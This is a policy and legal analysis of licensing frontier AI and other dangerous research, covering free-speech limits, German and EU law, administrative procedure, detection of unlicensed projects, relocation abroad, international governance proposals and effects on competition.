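Constitutions rarely prevent a government from licensing drugs or reactors, because nobody has a special right to sell a medicine or run a power station. Research is closer to activities that constitutions protect, such as speaking, publishing and teaching. A legislature can usually require a licence for a dangerous experiment, but it has much less power to control what scientists say about it.

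### Experiments, code and model weights in US law

The US Constitution does not mention research, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to experiment separate from the First Amendment right to free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that nobody has a fundamental right to technological innovation. If so, a court would uphold a restriction on research that had any conceivable legitimate purpose, unless it also restricted speech. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977, during the recombinant DNA debate, that the First Amendment covers experiments because a scientist who cannot do the work has nothing to publish. But he accepted that the state may restrict methods that endanger people.

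AI is a harder case because developers write their experiments in code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and US export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code, the human-readable version of a program, was a form of expression among cryptographers. Mark and Scher infer that courts would protect the algorithms that AI engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads. They compare weights to object code, the version that only a computer reads, and report that the 1999 court refused to protect object code.

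That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 1999 judges expressed no opinion on object code and withdrew their ruling for a rehearing that never took place, as Krause (2026) notes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writing for another federal appeals court. However, the 2026 judgment supports the same conclusion about weights on different grounds. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. The court held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did, so the court never decided whether they were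 speech.

Under this test, a company that only sells access to a model would struggle to show that its weights express anything. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them would have a better case. The law could still change, because Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends that any licensing law for weights include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible, since the protections would be a small burden compared with losing the whole statute.

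Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the text that models produce. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because developers make editorial choices when they train a model. Columbia Journalism Review describes the opposing view that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged a higher court to review that decision. The dispute matters less for a training licence than for a release licence that depends on how the model answers particular questions.

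| Question | What US courts have decided | What Mark and Scher predict |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right to innovate? | The Supreme Court has not recognised one | Courts will not create one |
| Are algorithms speech? | Some code is, but appeals courts differ on when | Probably yes |
| Are weights speech? | The Supreme Court has not ruled | Probably not |
| Is a model's output speech? | The Supreme Court has not ruled | Probably, as the speech of the person using the model |
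| May the government ban a publication in advance? | Almost never | A ban on publishing AI research would need hard evidence of danger |

### Prior restraint and nuclear secrets

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that forbids a publication before it appears, instead of punishing the author afterwards. US courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a court may block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Those words come from a concurring opinion that only two justices signed, but they are a good guide to how much proof a judge would want.

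The main precedent for keeping research secret is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It restricts all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material or using that material to generate energy, unless officials release the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify them first. The rule covers university and company research as well as government work. In 1954 Congress gave industry access to some of the data and allowed officials to release any data whose release would not create an undue risk.

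Courts have directly tested the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule against the First Amendment only once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule. Prosecutions for leaking such data are also rare, partly because a trial might reveal more secrets. The Act's licensing rules for reactors have been used far more, so they are a safer model for a new law than its secrecy rules.

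Mark and Scher suggest that Congress could classify dangerous AI research in the same way, but they doubt that speculative risks would justify a prior restraint. When they wrote, they had no example of destruction by AI to cite. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government better evidence that AI agents can do real damage, but it falls well short of showing that a particular paper would cause a catastrophe.

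Secrecy would also be harder to maintain in AI research than it was in nuclear research. In 1940 physicists in the United States, encouraged by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. The secrecy worked because few people knew the result and a reactor needed scarce materials. Many more people do AI research, and some of them can try a new method on an ordinary computer.

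A licensing scheme is easier to defend than a secrecy rule because it lets the applicant go ahead if the evidence is good enough. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for when a licence controls speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last conflicts with the usual rule in safety licensing, which is that the applicant must prove the project is safe. A statute can keep that rule for experiments and put the burden on the agency for anything that resembles publication.

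The standard of review also depends on what the rule targets. If it singles out a subject, such as answers about biological weapons, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the rule applies regardless of what is said, it only has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think an AI licensing law could pass even the stricter test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a human-rights group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two terrorist organisations, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. The analogy is fairly strong for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but they concede that it is weaker for a model that might escape human control, because judges may find that danger too abstract.

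### Freedom of research in Germany and the EU

Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of research. Unlike the guarantee of free expression, it has no clause that lets ordinary laws limit this freedom. Parliament can restrict research only to protect something else the constitution protects. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning it works, is no harsher than necessary and does not limit freedom more than the protection justifies.

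German law required a permit for many animal experiments, but for years the country's constitution, the Basic Law, did not mention animals. Courts therefore let officials check only whether a scientist's justification was plausible, not whether they agreed with it. Parliament had to amend the Basic Law in 2002 to give animal welfare more weight. A law against catastrophic research would not face that obstacle, because the Basic Law already protects life and health and obliges the state to defend them. Germany also licenses other research, including work with human embryonic stem cells. In 2010 its Constitutional Court upheld disputed parts of the Genetic Engineering Act, partly because scientists had not yet settled the long-term risks.

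The German federal government asked the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, to examine biosecurity after two teams made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The Council's report, *Biosecurity* (2014), mainly addresses research whose results others could directly misuse to cause great harm. The Council estimated that German scientists start fewer than ten such projects a year. It based this on a US review that had found ten, reasoning that Germany spends less on research. The method is rough, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, there would be fewer than 100 projects a year, which one national body could review.

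The Council accepted that the state may restrict research to protect life and health. It recommended that Parliament define this kind of research in a statute and require scientists to consult a central commission before they begin. If scientists may continue after hearing the advice, a duty to consult is easier to justify as proportionate than a licence, but it offers less protection against someone determined to go ahead.

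Parliament did not pass such a law in the decade that followed. Instead, the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up a joint committee to promote self-regulation. More than 100 universities and institutes now have ethics committees that advise on security-relevant projects. Their advice can help a scientist who is unsure about a project, but it is not legally binding.

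Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. It binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. Any limit must have a basis in law, be proportionate and leave the essence of the freedom intact. Requiring prior consent for research can be compatible with Article 13, since EU law already requires it for work with the riskiest genetically modified micro-organisms.

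It is less clear whether governments can require a licence to publish research. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his H5N1 paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside two years later without deciding whether the government had been right.

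### Authority, reasons and a hearing

A licensing law that respects free speech can still fail if the agency goes beyond its powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that a US agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ruled that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

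Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier AI in general. The Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict dangerous products. Congress would therefore have to grant the power explicitly. It can leave details to the agency, such as which test score triggers the need for a licence, as long as it gives an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice. The Supreme Court confirmed that fairly lenient requirement in 2025.

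The agency must also give reasons for its decisions, and courts strike down decisions that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the evidence. The scoring system in the 2024 draft of the Responsible AI Act would be vulnerable to such a challenge, because officials would have to explain why one total score was safe and a slightly lower one was not.

A licence holder has a stronger right to a hearing than an applicant. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Judges weigh what the holder would lose, how likely a mistake is and how much a fuller procedure would burden the public. In an emergency, the hearing can come later, as the Court accepted in a 1908 case about the seizure of spoiled food.

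Mark and Scher suggest short licences that lapse unless renewed, so that nobody acquires an indefinite right to continue. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies work, someone who applies for renewal in time usually keeps the licence until the agency decides. A slow agency could therefore let a dangerous project run for months after its licence was due to expire. To prevent this, the licensing statute would have to exempt the most dangerous class from that rule.

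An application may also contain trade secrets. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress had changed the rules to allow disclosure. A licensing statute should therefore specify from the start what the agency may publish and which outside experts may see the rest.

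Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing companies to publish information can also raise a free-speech problem. California requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. The AI company xAI asked a judge to suspend that law and appealed when the judge refused, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A requirement to file confidentially with a licensing agency should be easier to defend because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything.

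### The export order against Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act when it avoids these procedures. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, as the Center for American Progress notes. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

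The order's legal basis was uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented use of export law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), considered the legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objected that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that giving someone access to a model is an export.

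Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Lawfare reported that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Failure to give reasons and unequal treatment are strong grounds for a challenge under ordinary administrative law, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual provisions on court review.

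On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. The rapid correction is welcome, but Anthropic depended on officials to make it. A licensing statute could let officials give written reasons within a few days after such an order, so providing them need not delay it.

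### How to make the procedures faster

A major federal rule normally goes to the White House for up to 90 days, then to the public for 30 to 60 days of comments, then back to the White House for up to 90 more. These steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this approval can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the White House's final review is included.

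If the agency completed one process before starting the other, it would need 508 days. With AI algorithms improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of

6^(508/365) ≈ 12

in that time. Agencies can often run the two processes together, so this is close to the worst case. The delay also applies to new rules, not to each licence. If Congress puts a broad standard in the statute, the agency can apply it to an unfamiliar project without writing a rule first.

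Mark and Scher would exempt AI licensing from public comment and White House review. Agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause", and a court let aviation regulators do so in 2003 for rules that barred people considered security risks from holding pilots' licences. But judges interpret the exception narrowly. In 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask requirement on public transport, partly because the health agency had improperly relied on the exception. An explicit exemption would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would lose a chance to hear about mistakes in its rules before they take effect.

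| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precise triggers | People know whether they need a licence, and courts are less likely to find the law vague | The technology outgrows them |
| Interim orders | The agency can stop dangerous work now and hold a hearing within days | They also stop safe work, and officials may keep renewing them |
| Interim rules | A new threshold applies at once, and the public comments afterwards | The agency has less reason to listen once the rule is in force |
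| Expedited court review | One court decides by a fixed date | Judges have little time to understand the evidence |
| Sunset clauses | The legislature has to reconsider the law | The law can lapse while the danger remains |

New Jersey's gun-file law covers files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed called this wording vague because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause rejected the argument because the law depends on what the file can do, not on the recipient's skill. Drafters of a licensing statute could be similarly precise by describing a dangerous result in the statute and leaving numerical thresholds to interim rules that expire after a year unless the agency confirms them.

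Sunset clauses suit those interim rules better than the whole statute. In July 2023 Congress let the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire, and inspectors lost their authority over more than 3,000 sites even though the chemicals were just as dangerous as before.

### A clause that would probably fail, and a better one

A legislature worried about engineered viruses might write:

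> No person may conduct, publish or discuss research that could contribute to a catastrophe without the agency's permission.

A US court would probably strike down a clause that requires permission to "publish or discuss" research that "could contribute to a catastrophe". The clause would impose a prior restraint on a great deal of ordinary science. Its second phrase might describe a vaccine study or a physics lecture, so nobody could tell what the law covers. The clause also contains no standard for refusing permission, no deadline and no route to a court, so officials could silence a scientist they disliked. In Germany, it would fail the proportionality test because narrower rules could protect the public equally well.

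This version has a better chance:

> (1) No person may, without a licence, modify a virus listed in the Schedule in a way that is reasonably likely to let it spread through the air between mammals. (2) The agency must grant a licence unless it finds, on evidence it has shown the applicant, that the work would create a credible risk of mass death that no licence condition would adequately reduce. (3) The agency must decide within 60 days and give written reasons. The applicant may challenge a refusal or a delay in court. (4) This section does not restrict publishing, teaching or discussing research.

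The new clause regulates a physical act and describes it by its likely result. An equivalent clause for AI would cover training or running a model with specified dangerous abilities, but not writing or discussing the algorithm. Releasing model weights would need a separate section with the four safeguards for speech, because courts may yet decide that weights are protected speech.

A court would also consider why the agency refused a licence. Refusing because the virus might escape addresses a danger of the experiment itself. A court would be more likely to object if the agency refused because terrorists might learn from the paper, since it would then be using the licence to suppress knowledge. The same problem arises if the agency grants the licence on condition that officials approve the paper. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the CIA enforce such a condition against a former officer, but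 he had signed a secrecy agreement to get a job with access to state secrets. A private scientist would not be seeking that access and would need the licence to work at all.

Subsection 4 therefore leaves a gap, because a licensed team could publish a method that others misuse. In the H5N1 case, a US advisory board first recommended that the teams leave out important methods, then agreed to publication of revised papers. Both steps were voluntary. The legislature could also let the government ask a court to block publication of a specific document if it can prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Few requests would succeed, and an order would achieve little once someone else had the information, as the government found when it tried to block an article about the hydrogen bomb.

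## Unlicensed projects and projects abroad

People who ignore a licensing law do not apply for licences, so the agency has to learn about their projects from someone else, such as an equipment supplier, an employee, or an inspector. Other people stay within the law by moving their work to a country that does not require a licence.

### Finding work that nobody declared

Suppliers are often the best source of information about these projects, because every project has to get its materials somewhere. Cloud companies already record who rents their chips and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these records cover the main facts a regulator would need. A know-your-customer rule, borrowed from banking, would also require companies to record who owns the customer and what the customer says the chips are for. But each company has records only of its own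 customers, and none has records of chips that developers own themselves.

A developer could therefore hide a large training run by splitting it. On Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. If a developer divides them equally among ten cloud companies, each company sees a tenth of the total. A rule requiring companies to warn the agency at half the threshold would then produce no warnings. The agency could add up the pieces if every company reported to one register and customers could not use shell companies to hide their identity. Electricity data would also help, because large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time.

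Governments can also register equipment. The Harvard biologist George Church has suggested licensing DNA synthesizers, fitting them with electronic locators and programming them to refuse dangerous sequences. Grant Wilson, a lawyer, endorses the idea in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* but notes that people could already buy the machines on eBay. A register that starts with new machines would not include the ones already in circulation.

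Employees may know about a project that left no unusual purchase records. Wilson would oblige scientists to report colleagues who break the rules, as American lawyers must. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on an illegal project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 staff, the chance that someone does is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With three staff it is 3%. But fear can keep even a huge project secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, reached Britain only in 1989, 17 years after the treaty that banned the work.

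| Method | What it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports | Few suppliers, verified customers, one place to combine the reports | Equipment people already own, or buy abroad |
| Equipment registers | A count of existing machines, and a duty to report resale | Old or home-made machines |
| Whistleblowers | A safe channel, protection from dismissal, an exemption from secrecy agreements | Very small teams, and states that punish informers |
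| Inspection | A known address, a right of entry, inspectors who understand the work | Sites that nobody has reported |

All four methods work less well when the inputs are cheap. Suppose suppliers fill a million orders for synthetic DNA a year and ten come from unlicensed projects. A screening test that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 alarms, of which nine would be real. Investigators would have to check about 1,100 customers for each offender they found. By contrast, if only 50 customers could buy enough chips for a frontier training run, an agency could visit them all. Heavy penalties do not make up for poor detection, because they deter few people who expect to escape notice.

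### What stem cell research shows about relocation

Critics of strict licensing argue that it moves dangerous work instead of stopping it. The American physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. When work moves abroad, the original country's inspectors lose access to it, and the country probably loses some of its influence over international standards.

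The best evidence comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtained by destroying embryos. In August 2001 the US government stopped funding work on newly created lines of these cells. Other countries, including Germany and Italy, restricted the research itself. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers in the field and compared their authors' locations with those in two less controversial fields.

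| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The United States kept its share, but it had withdrawn only federal money. Researchers could still use private funds, and states provided $250 million in 2007 alone. American scientists also chose co-authors from permissive countries 3.9 times as often as from restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Some of the work could therefore move abroad without the scientists moving.

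The restrictive countries are a closer parallel to a strict licensing law, and their share of embryonic stem cell research was about 60% lower than their share of other stem cell research. The Scientist's *Policies stymie stem cell progress* describes a similar result from Aaron Levine, who compared 16 countries. Neither comparison proves that projects moved. German scientists may have switched to adult stem cells, and countries that disapproved of embryo research might have done less of it anyway. In surveys for *Policy considerations for states supporting stem cell research* (Levine, 2008), stem cell scientists strongly preferred permissive American states, and those in restrictive states were relatively mobile. A few prominent researchers left the United States, such as Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Britain in 2001.

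Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine said that American reluctance gave them a chance to compete. The restrictions may therefore have encouraged new research abroad as well as moving existing projects there.

Some relocation does not make a licensing law useless. Suppose that licensing halves the risk from each project that stays, while a project that leaves becomes twice as dangerous because nobody supervises it. If a fraction *m* of projects leave, the total risk compared with having no law is

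0.5(1 − *m*) + 2*m* = 0.5 + 1.5*m*

The law makes the world safer as long as fewer than a third of the projects move abroad. It is less effective if the most reckless teams are the most likely to move, which seems plausible.

### Market access, scarce inputs and mutual recognition

A large country can make foreign developers follow its rules by controlling access to its customers. Since 2002, foreign facilities that make food for American consumers have had to register with the FDA, as Wilson points out. A licensing law could similarly bar an AI model from sale unless its developer had trained it under an accepted licence, wherever the training took place. Companies would have a strong reason to comply, but the law would have no effect on military laboratories or terrorist groups, because they don't need customers.

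Controlling scarce inputs, such as AI chips, reaches further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a digital key to perform a set number of operations. When the operations run out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes time-limited keys for large training runs. If a developer broke the rules, an authority could stop its runs by refusing to renew the keys.

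These locks would not affect chips that people already own. Whoever issued the keys could also switch off computers in other countries, which many governments would find hard to accept. By September 2026, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had already accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Requiring signatures from several countries would reduce the danger of abuse, but each of them could then block the others' projects.

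Under a mutual recognition agreement, each agency accepts the others' licences, so a developer applies once and can work or sell in all the member countries. This makes staying in a strict country less of a disadvantage. But applicants will choose the most lenient agency, so members need common minimum standards, access to one another's evidence and a right to stop accepting a licence. Aviation regulators had that right in March 2019, when China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. The EU's regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

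### Wilson's treaty, the CIGI convention and an IAEA for AI

If all the important countries had the same rules, moving a project abroad would achieve little. Wilson proposed a treaty in 2013 to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with room to add other technologies. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and could require permits, ban a technology or set laboratory rules. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally, announce regulated work in advance and open their records to inspectors. Governments would pay for significant damage caused by their failure to regulate a laboratory properly.

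The expert body could act without asking every government, but a majority or two-thirds of member countries could overrule it. This would be faster than negotiating a new treaty for each danger. But it would require countries to let foreigners ban their research, and Wilson does not explain why a leading power would agree.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a design that leaves more to national governments. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that countries first sign a convention on general aims, then negotiate separate protocols on specific problems. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

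| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions, though governments may set their own |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, usually national, under global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

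An international agency would accredit the national bodies that issue licences, and would issue licences itself in countries that have no such body. This would provide the common standards countries need to recognise each other's licences. Where scientists disagree about a risk, regulators would follow the most cautious reasonable estimate.

The third tier, a single laboratory, would end the race between companies, but a theft or an accident there would involve the most dangerous systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that much of the monitoring technology is not ready and that nobody has settled how to persuade countries to join. They add that if AI advances quickly, the members would also have to keep computing power away from everyone outside the system.

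*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation with institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developers would notify their governments before frontier training runs, and companies would report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency's board can refer violations to the UN Security Council.

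The IAEA's record is mixed. Before 1991, its inspectors mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme. A stronger agreement in 1997 gave them wider access, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors of AI projects would have a further difficulty, because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms, barely changes.

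### R Street's case against global control

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, considers global control of AI unwise and unworkable. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that governments will not limit their own computing power while their rivals expand. Britain announced a plan to "turbocharge growth" with AI on the same day in March 2023 that campaigners called for a pause in training the largest models. Its technology minister pointed to £900 million for computing, including a supercomputer for large models. Thierer also argues that terrorists would ignore a treaty and that some governments would sign one and cheat, as the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq did with the ban on biological weapons.

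Thierer also objects to the surveillance that global control would need. Inspectors would have to watch harmless research as well as dangerous research, since the underlying science is much the same. Scientists might give up useful work for fear of losing trade secrets, and a world government strong enough to monitor every laboratory could become a permanent tyranny. Thierer would instead rely on professional codes, voluntary standards and constant contact between governments, and would have the United States keep pace with its adversaries.

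The surveillance objection is convincing against monitoring every scientist, but much less convincing against inspecting a few huge data centres. Thierer's comparison with uranium has a similar limit. Data and computing power are easier to get than uranium and have countless innocent uses, but frontier training still needs so many chips that few organisations can afford them. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so cheating on it is weaker evidence against a treaty with inspections, though Iraq also deceived the IAEA's inspectors.

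Thierer's political prediction has proved more accurate. No government has accepted an international licensing body for AI, and a voluntary code would do little to stop a developer who expected to win a race by ignoring it.

### Where governments stand

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Deccan Herald noted that this conflicted with the United States' rejection of centralised international control. The American view prevailed the following September, when ministers from the G20 countries adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It calls on members to preserve national sovereignty, use existing regulators where appropriate and write new rules only for gaps in existing law.

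China and Russia supported the principles too. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) interprets China's support as tactical and reports that European delegates still had reservations. The principles do not rule out licensing, since a country could argue that its existing laws do not cover dangerous training runs. But they call for governments to weigh the drawbacks of delay and describe international cooperation as voluntary.

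Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to go further. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
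- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these requires a licence. The third comes closest, but an expert who can check a developer's work may have no power to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute had just warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). If the institute is right, independent experts would sometimes find that nobody can show a system is safe, and the compact does not specify what should happen then.

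Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Waiting protects British companies from stricter rules than their competitors face. However, if every country waits for the others, none will gain experience running a licensing agency, and that experience would make an international standard easier to write.

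### Licensing and the largest companies

Licensing can protect established companies from new competitors, because an application costs a small company as much as a large one. A $5 million application would add 0.5% to a training budget of $1 billion, but 25% to one of $20 million. Large companies can also afford to wait for a decision, and their staff learn what the agency wants.

Drug regulation offers some evidence that strict rules can favor large companies. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that stricter American rules after 1962 had cut the research productivity of small drug companies far more than that of large ones. The largest companies gained enough from weaker competition to make up for their own losses. Data protection law had a similar effect without any licensing. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers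 soon after the EU's privacy rules took effect in 2018, and that the supplier market became more concentrated.

Small biotechnology companies still discover many new drugs, although they often sell them to larger firms before the final trials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a compute threshold would exempt small AI developers, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. This is a good argument while the threshold stays high, but not if the agency lowers it every year. Nobody has measured how licensing affects AI competition, because no country has licensed frontier training.

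An agency can reduce the burden by charging small applicants less, publishing examples of successful safety cases and letting newcomers rely on evidence it has already accepted. Some proposals would limit entry on purpose. Wilson would cap the number of dangerous laboratories at what regulators can supervise, and CIGI's third tier would allow only one. The legislature may want fewer developers for the most dangerous projects, but the public would then need some protection against the power of those that remain.
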